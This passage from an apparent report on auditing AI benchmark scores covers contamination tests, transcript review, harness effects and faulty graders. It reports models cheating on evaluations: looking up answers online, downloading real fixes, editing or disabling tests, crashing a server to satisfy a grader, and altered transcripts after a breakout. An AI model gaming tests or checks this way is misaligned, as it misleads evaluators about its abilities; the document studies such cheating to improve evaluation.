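Confirmed incidents were rarer. Yang and colleagues found them in four configurations, all through the harness. Three were in current versions, and the fourth was in an older version of a programming benchmark. They confirmed no cases of retrieval in the configurations they audited. The leaderboard's records list 29 visits to copies of one benchmark, but those came from a different harness.

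Researchers tested how easily a web search would find the answers to 20 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They ran two searches per task, one for its identifier and one for a distinctive phrase from its description. Of the 40 searches, 35 returned something about the task in the top ten results. The solution was directly reachable in 7 searches and partly reachable in 23. An agent with web access could therefore have found many of these fixes, but the searches don't show that any agent did.

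Two of the researchers made the judgments separately before comparing them. They agreed on 77% of the individual entries, but they agreed on the status of incidents in only four of the nine configurations. A certifier who used this method would need tighter definitions, or different inspectors could give the same environment different ratings.

### Looking for traces of training

The most direct check is to split each task into overlapping sequences of, say, ten words and search the training data for them. A match shows that the text was in the data, but not that the model remembers it or that it affected an answer. The search requires access to the training data, which many developers keep secret.

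Checks that look for matching wording miss reworded test items. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which such items passed the filters, yet training on them raised a fairly small model to the level of GPT-4. A second language model can look for passages with the same meaning, but Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out in *EvalSafetyGap* that this is expensive and depends on how good the second model is.

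Likelihood tests don't need the training data. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and it usually finds text from its training less surprising than new text. Most tokens in any sentence are easy to predict, so the test called Min-K% uses only the *k*% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. It averages their logarithms:

$$M_k(x) = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{i \in E} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}),$$

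where *E* is the set of those tokens in the text *x*. Take a text of 20 tokens and a *k* of 10, which leaves two tokens. If the model gave them probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01, the average is about −5.8. If it gave them 0.2 and 0.3, the average is about −1.4, which suggests that the model had seen the text. The inspector sets the dividing line with texts that are known to be in or out of the training data.

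The test requires the model's token probabilities, which a developer may not release. It also works less well on reworded text. Ulurmak and Kurban note that the right cutoff may differ between model families. Commonplace text can score high even if it was never in the training data.

An inspector who can only send prompts can still try to get the model to recite an answer, as OpenAI did with the Django fix. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence of a clean environment than a successful one is of contamination, because the model may need a different prompt or may have learned something useful from the answer that it can't repeat word for word.

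### Did exposure raise the score?

To answer this, evaluators can give the model new tasks that match the old ones in kind and difficulty. If the new tasks are clean, the score on them estimates *a*. The difference between the two scores is then

$$S - a = p(b - a),$$

which is the inflation itself. The evaluators don't need to know which tasks the model had seen, and ordinary access to the model is enough.

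Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, checked for contamination of GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. It wrote a new set, GSM1K, in the same style and at the same difficulty. As Ulurmak and Kurban summarize the results, some leading models did about equally well on both sets, while several versions of Phi and Mistral, two model families, did noticeably worse on the new one. Models with stronger signs of exposure to GSM8K in a likelihood test also tended to show larger drops. Together, the drops and the likelihood results are stronger evidence of contamination than either alone, because a harder set of problems would not explain the link between them.

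Rewriting old tasks takes less work than writing new ones. An evaluator can change the names and numbers in a problem, or add an irrelevant fact, without changing the skill it requires. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing these changes before scoring and reporting the scores on both the original and rewritten tasks, with their margins of error. ConStat compares a model's result on the benchmark with the result predicted from its performance on a reference benchmark. The reliability of all these comparisons depends on how well the two sets of tasks match.

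In software repair, Liang and colleagues found that models were much better at naming the files to change for SWE-bench Verified tasks than for tasks from other projects, but differences between the projects might have explained the gap. To control for this, Yang and colleagues paired 199 benchmark tasks with bug fixes from the same projects that were not in the benchmark. The fixes in each pair were similar in size and less than about a year apart. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash received only the project's name and the issue, without tools, and could name up to three files.

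Nearly a third of the benchmark issues, and almost as many of the matched issues, already contained the name of a correct file. The researchers dropped every pair in which either issue did, along with one pair whose issues turned out to concern the same bug, leaving 100 pairs. GPT-4.1 named a correct file in 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the matched ones, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 64% and 57%. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −3 to +23 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and from −7 to +21 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

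These intervals include both no difference and a very large one, so the experiment is inconclusive. Because the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, about 170 pairs would have been enough to distinguish a 10-point gap from zero. A 5-point margin would require nearly 700 pairs, but the benchmark has only 500 tasks.

More pairs would not have resolved the doubts about how well the benchmark and comparison tasks matched. The comparison tasks were also public, so the models may have trained on them, which would hide some of the effect. But the benchmark's creators had selected issues with clear descriptions, which could produce a gap between the two sets without any memorization. Naming the right file is only one step in a repair, so even a firm result would not show how much memorization inflates the benchmark score.

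In a second experiment, the models had to reconstruct lines of the real fix, and a program checked for exact matches. Human reviewers found five answers in their sample that clearly reproduced a fix, but the program had caught only one. The researchers declined to draw conclusions from the program's results. Without the human check, they might have reported that models rarely reproduce fixes.

### Reading the transcripts

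A model that looks up an answer during the test usually leaves a record. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST described how the centre searched its old test transcripts for cheating. They say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it, and solves the task in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement." The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

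They distinguish solution contamination, in which the model gets information that improperly reveals the answer, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the intended task. The remedies differ, since isolation helps against solution contamination but a better grader is needed against gaming. CAISI found these minimum rates of successful cheating:

| Benchmark | What models did | Kind | Share of transcripts |
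|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read newer versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (software vulnerabilities) | Overwhelmed the server without using the specified vulnerability | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

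In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a crafted request that would put a server into an endless loop. Instead, it sent random data continuously until the server stopped responding, and the grader accepted this. Several models found the same loopholes in particular tasks, so a few faulty tasks account for much of the 4.8%. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, a post by ddkang, reports that two major fixes to the public version lowered agents' success rates.

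Averages across models can also hide problems concentrated in one or two of them. CAISI ran each of five models on 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks. OpenAI's o3 was the model in both cases of reading newer code, and its o4-mini was the model in all five cases of fitting code to the tests. Counting those five as failures would lower o4-mini's score by 1 point and leave the other four models' scores unchanged.

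Failed attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess the secret string that solves the puzzle on at least one Cybench task, and none succeeded. Some models edited the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but the grader restores the original tests before scoring. A harness without that step might have passed these attempts, so a certifier should review failed attempts as well as successful ones.

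CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how three language models reviewed each transcript because there were too many for people to read. The models received a list of known tricks with examples, the original score and the intended solution. Each rated its confidence from 1 to 10 and pointed to the relevant messages. CAISI counted cases with an average confidence of at least 5, and its staff checked every successful case it reported. Supplying the intended solution made the reviewers much more reliable, especially on security puzzles, where the secret string may be hidden in many legitimate ways.

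This method requires complete transcripts, which usually only the evaluator has. It can also miss cases, so the rates are minimums. After a breakout, even a complete transcript may be unreliable. Angulo and colleagues report that transcripts from the July 2026 incident had been altered, and they therefore want evaluators to monitor the barrier separately.

### How much do clean transcripts prove?

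Suppose that reviewers find no incident in *n* transcripts. If the true rate of incidents is *r* and the transcripts are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes the chance 5%:

$$(1 - r)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 clean transcripts, the rate could still be about 1%, and with 3,000 it could be about 0.1%.

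Such a limit can still be useful. If at most 1% of runs involved a look-up and the model solves half the tasks unaided, look-ups added no more than half a percentage point to its score. That would be precise enough to compare models that are 5 points apart.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers catch every incident. If they catch only half, the limit doubles. It also assumes that runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same task are not, because a loophole in the task is there every time. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench had 15 tasks. If someone ran each of them 20 times and found no incidents, 3/*n* would give a limit of 1%. But those runs sample only 15 tasks, so the limit on the share of similar tasks with an exploited loophole is about 18%.

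### Can "none detected" certify a clean training corpus?

Ulurmak and Kurban argue that no check can show that an environment is free of contamination. They say evaluators should report "no contamination detected" as a statement about what one method could find with one kind of access. A text search misses reworded text, a likelihood test also misses much of it, and neither covers a source document that nobody thought to look for. A clean result can also go out of date if the developer later collects data that includes the tasks.

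A negative result can still be informative, depending on how often the test detects contamination. Suppose there is an even chance that a benchmark was in the training data, and that a test detects 60% of such cases and gives a false alarm in 5% of the others. A negative result then reduces the chance of contamination from 50% to about 30%. If the test detects only 10% of cases, the chance falls only to about 49%. An inspector therefore has to know how often the test succeeds on cases where the answer is known. The failed matching program of Yang and colleagues shows that this rate can be far lower than expected.

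A developer with the full training data could make a stronger statement, because it could search the data for exact copies of the tasks and truthfully report if there are none. An outside certifier with the same access could verify the search. But a search for exact copies detects only some direct contamination, and the model may still have learned from reworded tasks, source documents or thousands of similar problems.

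Certifiers need to know whether a benchmark score supports a claim. Comparing it with the model's score on new tasks tests this more directly than checking the training corpus, so they may not need a clean corpus. If the model scores at most 2 points higher on the benchmark than on well-matched new tasks, with a small margin of error, then exposure to the benchmark's tasks matters little for most purposes. The comparison would still miss distributional contamination, which raises both scores if the new tasks follow the old pattern.

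An evaluator who enters "unknown" on the form from Angulo and colleagues should also say whether no one could verify the matter, no one checked, or someone knows but won't disclose it. The reason matters because an evaluator can run a check that was skipped, but only the developer can supply facts about its training data. Of the 38 documents in their final analysis, 5% fully reported controls on direct contamination, and none addressed all five types of contamination.

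### What prevention adds and costs

Running tests offline prevents models from looking up answers on the web. After its review, CAISI decided to run coding tests fully offline, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. In cybersecurity tests, it lets models install software and visit approved sites, because models also used the internet for legitimate purposes such as reading documentation. Blocking all access could make a model look less capable than it would be in ordinary use. Evaluators also have to find and delete any answers left in the environment, since running tests offline doesn't remove them.

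CAISI also rewrote its instructions, and those for CVE-Bench now state that crashing the server without using the specified vulnerability counts as failure. Angulo and colleagues argue that instructions don't qualify as a control, because a certificate can't depend on whether the system under test obeys them. Clear rules are still necessary, because reviewers can't fairly call something a violation if nobody prohibited it, but evaluators have to enforce them through isolation or transcript review.

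New tasks are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. LiveBench, for example, regularly replaces its questions with ones based on recent sources. Someone has to keep writing and checking new questions, and scores from different months are comparable only if the difficulty stays the same. Ulurmak and Kurban suggest keeping some tasks fixed as anchors, although these become more exposed with time.

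Private tasks stay uncontaminated longer, but outsiders can't inspect them for flaws like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. Some benchmarks therefore combine public and private tasks. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language, according to the consortium's *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* Developers can study the public prompts, so the private ones may still resemble prompts they have seen.

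Testing can also expose private tasks. If an evaluator sends them to a commercial model over the internet, the developer receives them in plain text. Contracts can forbid the developer from keeping them, but the evaluator has to trust that nobody keeps them by mistake. The evaluator could run the model on its own computers, but developers rarely share the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

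### Google DeepMind's double-blind test

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a way around this problem. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from 2025, in which neither side could see the other's material. AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, tested the model with AILuminate prompts that no model had processed before, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts.

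The tests ran in a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted so that even the computer's operator can't read it. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. The enclave starts and computes a fingerprint of the software loaded in it. It signs the fingerprint with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into the chip.
2. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it agreed to.
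3. The developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the prompts, both encrypted.
4. Each side approves the code that will run. Either may hide parts of its code if the software confirms that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

If every step works, the cryptography gives each side strong assurance about which software is running and prevents the cloud provider from reading the data. It can't guarantee the software is harmless, so someone has to inspect it. Both sides must also trust that the chip maker and the cloud provider aren't working together against them.

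The pilot fell short of the full procedure. Google's code for running the model included proprietary parts that AVERI could not inspect and that the list of approved functions did not cover. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint. Google's own services signed and verified the report on the software, so the company that owned the model and ran the cloud also took part in the verification.

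Isaac and colleagues write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." The technical report supports only the weaker claim that Google could not see them if its uninspected code and its verification services worked as described. This setup still protects better against accidental leaks than sending Google the prompts in plain text. An evaluator who suspects Google of deliberate cheating would want the code and the services checked.

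The method protects the prompts only once testing begins. It does not show what was in the model's training data, so derivative, temporal and distributional contamination are all still possible.

The encryption slows the computation by less than 5%, and Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review took more effort. Google's model ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip, whereas larger models would need many enclaves connected by encrypted links. The pilot was still a large advance on the first trial in 2024. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes that trial, in which Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute tried the same software on GPT-2, an old public model, with public questions.

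## How much do tools and settings change a score?

A model's score can vary widely with its tools and settings, even if the model has never seen the answers. In September 2026, one model scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games with one harness and 99.9% with another. In software repair, switching harnesses usually changes recent models' scores less, often by no more than the difference between two runs with the same setup. The effect depends on the model, so an inspector can't give a harness the same grade for every model.

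### Epoch AI's software-repair tests

Epoch AI is a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of model developers. Its *SWE-bench Verified* describes how it runs that benchmark, which it now labels "Flawed". The model works in a simple loop in which it takes an action, sees the result and gets a reminder of how many tokens it has left. It can run commands and has two tools for editing files.

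The budget is 2 million tokens of new text plus 20 million tokens of text that the provider has already processed and stored. A model that exceeds either limit has to submit its code as it stands. Epoch blocks network access and deletes any version history that postdates the issue, because that history contains the real fix.

Epoch uses only 484 of the 500 tasks, since the other 16 don't run reliably on its computers. If a model solves a share *a* of the 484 and a share *b* of the 16, leaving out the 16 changes its score by

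$$a - \frac{484a + 16b}{500} = \frac{16}{500}(a - b) = 0.032(a - b).$$

Leaving out the 16 tasks therefore changes a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, which would happen if a model solved all of the other 484 and none of the 16. A model that solves 60% of the 484 could gain at most 1.9 points. The real effect is probably much smaller, because models have solved 11 of the 16 at least once in other test runs. On the benchmark's own leaderboard, leaving out the 16 would change GPT-5 Mini's score only from 59.9% to 59.8%. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks, so the same calculation gives a limit of 4.6 points.

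On 12 February 2026, Epoch upgraded its harness, environments and token limits and retested key models. It reports that performance improved "significantly" but gives no before-and-after scores for individual models. Because Epoch changed all three at once, the new scores can't show which change mattered most. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a blog post, puts GPT-5.1 at 68% in Epoch's tests and 76.3% in OpenAI's. That gap is between two evaluators, so it doesn't show how much scores rose after Epoch's upgrade. Epoch's main graph now leaves out all results from before the upgrade, which prevents readers from comparing one model's old score with another's new one.

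### The settings to record

An evaluator should record at least seven settings, each of which can move a score in either direction.

| Setting | How it can raise a score | How it can lower a score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Warns the model about something the grader rejects | Omits a rule that the grader enforces |
| Tools | Make it easier to find and edit files | Differ from those the model trained with |
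| Context management | Keeps earlier findings available | Discards them, or ends the attempt when the record is too long |
| Network access | Gives access to documentation, or to the answer | If blocked, disables tools or tasks that need it |
| Token and time limits | Leave room to test and correct the work | Cut off an unfinished attempt |
| Number of attempts | One success in several tries counts | Every try has to succeed |
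| Model provider | Supports the features the model needs | Returns errors or incomplete replies |

Prompt wording matters little in simple benchmarks. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, with different prompts and levels of randomness. Scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but runs with identical settings varied about as much. In software repair, a single instruction may matter more. Epoch tells models not to modify the tests, because a model might otherwise rename a function throughout the code and tests, then fail the original tests, which still use the old name.

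Some models need particular tools much more than others. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models on SWE-bench Verified in three harnesses: Claude Code, a similar product called OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a command line. When they removed either the file-editing tools or the command line from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 came within one task of its usual result on the 45 hardest tasks. But they cite a study in which models trained on records from one harness scored up to 29 points lower in another.

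The format a model uses to call tools may also affect its score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares two formats on τ-bench, a test of customer-service tasks. GPT-4o solved 10 of 15 tasks with the provider's built-in tool calls and 6 of 15 with the ReAct format. With so few tasks, chance could explain much of this difference, since the score from a single run can vary by about two tasks.

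Mini-SWE-agent has no context management, so an attempt ends when its transcript exceeds the model's context window. This happened in 11 of 45 attempts by Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. Most of these attempts were on tasks that the model also failed in the other two harnesses, so context management would probably have added few passes.

Network access had a far larger effect on the validity of the results. In early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. CAISI's transcript review had found models successfully using newer code in only 0.1% of cases, so a low rate with one set of models does not guarantee a low rate with another. Liu and Han discarded these runs and blocked the network. They then had to install part of OpenCode's search tool by hand, because that part is normally downloaded on first use.

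The effect of a limit can depend on the harness. Qwen3.8-27B often reached the maximum length of a single reply. Claude Code then prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts on the larger set of 445 tasks ended that way, and all but one failed. The model scored 70.1% in OpenCode, compared with 78.2% in Claude Code and 79.3% in mini-SWE-agent. When Liu and Han reran the affected tasks with a higher maximum, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. This suggests that incomplete replies contributed to the lower score, although the rise could be due to chance (*p* = 0.076).

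When attempts have a time limit, the score also depends on how fast the computers run. *Harness or Model?* (2026) stops each attempt after 1,200 seconds and grades whatever patch exists by then. On Liu and Han's own servers, each step took about twice as long in Claude Code as in the other harnesses, so they generally gave it twice as much time. With the same limit as the others, it would have had time for about half as many steps.

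The rule for counting attempts can change a score more than any of these. If a model has a 60% chance of solving a task, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, while the chance that all three succeed is 0.6³, or about 22%. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends choosing the measure that matches how the deployment handles failure. The 94% figure suits a user who can check several attempts and keep a good one, while the 22% figure suits a system that works unattended. Evaluators should also record whether the model gets feedback between attempts. METR's study of maintainers did not allow such feedback.

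Several companies may host the same open model, and Epoch AI found that scores differed between these providers for every open model it tested. Some providers returned errors or incomplete replies. One didn't pass the reasoning-effort setting to the model, so the model performed the same at all three levels. The programming interface can also affect scores. The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and a widely used standard one.

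Developers' scores are easier to reproduce on tests that are simple to run. Epoch AI compared its GPQA-Diamond results for eight models with seven scores from the developers and one from an outside evaluator the developer endorsed. The largest gap was 2.8 points, and none of the gaps was statistically significant. GPQA-Diamond needs no tools and no long record of earlier steps, so evaluators have fewer ways to run it differently.

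### How much of the difference is chance?

Published scores for the same model sometimes differ widely between harnesses. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI reports differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, and considers the harness the most influential part of the benchmark's set-up. In the public leaderboard submissions analysed in *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks with nine different harnesses, a range of 29.8 points.

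These submissions were not a controlled experiment, because different teams made them at different times and some may have put more work into their systems. Three submissions with the same model and the same named harness solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, so the name of a harness isn't enough to identify the set-up. A certificate would have to give the exact version and configuration.

Liu and Han repeated runs with nothing changed to see how much results vary by chance. On the 45 hardest tasks, a repeat run typically changed the outcome of 13% of them. Switching harness also changed 13%, while switching model changed 26%. On the larger set, they could show that eight of the twelve differences between harnesses were at most 5 points.

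One comparison shows why a single run can mislead. In the first run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored the same to within 0.2 points in all three harnesses. In the second, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. With both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

The smaller differences may partly reflect better models. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tests ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. Models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (correlation −0.73), but there was no such pattern in the share of tasks with full marks (+0.16). As of 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% in mini-SWE-agent, so a better harness could add at most 3 points.

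### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The puzzle games mentioned at the start belong to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends partly on how many actions the player needs compared with human players.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for OpenAI's newest flagship model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts the record when it grows long. ARC Prize tested six levels of reasoning effort on games it does not publish.

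| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column and come from different levels of reasoning effort. At the same level, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 points at low effort. The harness also affects how much reasoning appears to help. More effort usually raises scores a great deal in the Standard harness, but it makes almost no difference in the other because every score there is near the maximum.

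The higher score also cost less to achieve, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort level, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced one-sixth as much output. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra also suggest that memory strongly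 affects scores in these games.

Comparing scores across the two harnesses makes progress look faster than it was. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says the outlet's launch coverage did this too. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over 7.8%.

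### A common harness or the provider's own?

ARC Prize defends its Standard harness because it gives every model the same minimal interface. ARC Prize also believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. SWE-bench similarly runs all language models in mini-SWE-agent when comparing them. A common harness prevents a developer from winning through better software around the model or adjustments specific to the test.

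OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the same settings as its products, because it trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction and customers use them that way. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4 models did better in OpenAI's Codex tool than in a harness with only a command line.

Both arguments are sound, but they support different claims. A buyer choosing between finished products needs results for each model in the harness that comes with it. A buyer who will put several models into the same in-house software needs results from a common harness, preferably that software. A claim about the most a model can do requires results from the strongest credible harness, which for Astra is the Provider Adapter rather than the Standard one.

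Even when models share the same interface, it can favour one over another, for instance if one relies on its private reasoning while another writes everything it needs into its notes. Publishing results from both harnesses avoids having to choose between them. ARC Prize now does this, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains how the two differ.

### When the order reverses

Suppose that two models have these scores, in percent:

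| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Model B | 50 | 80 | 65 |
| Average | 55 | 75 | 65 |

Model A scores 10 points higher than model B in harness 1 and 10 points lower in harness 2. Moving from harness 2 to harness 1 lowers A's score by 10 points and B's by 30. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of the harness depends on the model.

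A siting class gives a single estimate of added error that applies to every thermometer at a site. No single estimate would work for harness 1, because it lowers the scores of A and B by different amounts. An estimate of 10 points would be far too low for B. Subtracting the average loss of 20 points from the harness 2 scores would put A at 50 and B at 60, even though A scores higher than B on harness 1.

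Such reversals occur in the leaderboard data from Liu and colleagues, where one of two harnesses did better with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other with GPT-4o, and the two differences were 15 points apart. Six of their nine tests for interaction were statistically significant, although the data have the weaknesses already described. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports six reversals in nine comparisons, but the models in that experiment were within 5 points of each other in every harness, so small changes could reorder them.

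Tools and settings can also change scores outside coding. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tests whether models follow a bank's rules of conduct. One Qwen model ranked first of four in compliance (93.6%) when the harness included a reviewer, but last (82.1%) when the model had to search for the rules. Across all four models, the evidence that the harness's effect depends on the model was only suggestive (*p* = 0.07).

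An interaction can also change the size of a lead without reversing it. In Liu and Han's first runs on the larger set of tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was 3.4 points ahead of Qwen3.8-27B in mini-SWE-agent and 12.8 points ahead in OpenCode. A buyer might accept the weaker model for a lower price if the gap were 3.4 points, but not if it were 12.8.

### Separating the model from the harness

To measure these effects, evaluators can run a crossed experiment, in which every model works in every harness on the same tasks. They also repeat each combination with nothing changed. *MedicalHarness* (2026) divides each score in such an experiment into parts, which can be written as

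$$y_{mhr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mhr},$$

where *y* is the score of model *m* in harness *h* on run *r*, and *μ* is the average of all scores. The model effect *α* is how far the model's average lies above or below *μ*, and the harness effect *β* is the same for the harness. The interaction *γ* is what remains of a combination's average after subtracting *μ* and both effects. The last term, *ε*, is the difference between a single run and that average.

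In the example, *μ* is 65. Both models average 65, so their model effects are zero. The harness effects are −10 for harness 1 and +10 for harness 2. Without an interaction, model A would score 55 in harness 1, but it scores 60, so the interaction is +5. It is also +5 for B in harness 2, and −5 for the other two combinations. Neither model is better on average over the two harnesses, even though A is clearly ahead in harness 1 and B in harness 2.

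With only one run per combination, evaluators can't tell the interaction from chance. The number of tasks matters too. The interaction in the example amounts to 20 points, since harness 2 adds 30 points for B and 10 for A. If each score came from 500 separate tasks, the standard error of that figure would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.041,$$

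or about 4 points, with a 95% margin of about 8. An interaction of 20 points would be clear, but one of 5 points would not. Using the same tasks throughout usually reduces the error, because some tasks are hard for every model.

More tasks don't help if the evaluators tried too few harnesses. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, calculate how reliably a benchmark ranks models on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with unlimited tasks, the reliability cannot exceed

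$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2 / n},$$

where *σ*<sub>*M*</sub>² is the variance due to real differences between models, *σ*<sub>*MA*</sub>² is the variance due to interaction, and *n* is the number of harnesses. If the two variances are equal, the limit is 0.5 with one harness and 0.8 with four.

Across 22 agent benchmarks, this method gave a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking fixed combinations of model and harness, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. A certifier can therefore support a claim about a finished product much more easily than a claim about the model inside it.

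The size of an interaction also depends on what else is in the experiment. In *Harness-Bench*, removing one model from the analysis reduced the interaction between another model and the harness Goose from +4.6 to +1.9 points. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which analyses about 60,000 safety test results, attributes 0.5% of the variation to the harness on average and 1.5% to its interaction with the benchmark. A harness that makes little difference in one safety test may therefore matter more in another.

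A certificate for comparing models should list the models, harnesses and tasks in the crossed experiment it is based on. Before extending the certificate to a new model, the certifier would have to run that model in at least two of those harnesses.

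## How can tasks and graders be shown to work?

Even with well-chosen tools and settings, a score is wrong if the tasks are impossible or the grader misjudges the answers. Reviews in 2026 found faults in at least 16% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, about 30% in the benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as its replacement, and 42% in a set of very hard mathematics problems. Earlier estimates for SWE-bench Verified and the mathematics problems were 10% or less. Inspectors can look for faults by reading the tasks, searching models' answers for odd patterns, or running prepared solutions through the environment, but each method misses some.

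### Two ways to misjudge an answer

A grader can reject correct work, as the Pylint tests do when a patch lacks a function called `get_annotation`, or it can accept wrong work. Suppose that a model gets a share *c* of the tasks right, and that the grader rejects a share *r* of the correct answers and accepts a share *w* of the wrong ones. The score is then

$$S = c(1 - r) + (1 - c)w.$$

With *c* = 0.60, *r* = 0.10 and *w* = 0.15, the score is 0.54 + 0.06, or 0.60. This matches the model's true success rate, even though the grader has misjudged 12% of the tasks. A plausible score therefore doesn't show that the grader works.

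If the error rates are the same for every model, the gap between two models shrinks by the factor 1 − *r* − *w*. In this example, a true gap of 20 points would appear as 15, and the better model would still come first. But the rates can differ between models. A model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce the function names the tests expect, so the tests reject fewer of its correct answers. If it solves 56% of tasks and the tests reject 2% of those solutions, it scores about 55%. It would then outrank a model that solves 60% of tasks but has 10% of those solutions rejected, for a score of 54%.

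Wrong rejections matter more as models improve. With *r* at 10%, they cost a model 5 points if it gets half the tasks right and 9 points if it gets 90% right. They also make up a growing share of its failures. If the grader never accepts wrong work, the share of failures that are really correct answers is

$$\frac{cr}{cr + (1 - c)},$$

which is 9% for the weaker model and 47% for the stronger one. An auditor who looks only at what strong models fail should therefore expect to find many faults, even in a benchmark that is mostly sound.

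### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's audit in February 2026 examined such failures. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently, and another team checked every fault they reported.

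All of these tasks had survived an earlier review. When OpenAI put the benchmark together in 2024, three engineers independently judged each of 1,699 candidates, and OpenAI kept fewer than a third. The 59.4% in which the new reviewers still found serious faults divides as follows:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow. They required a detail that the issue did not mention, such as the function name in the Pylint task.
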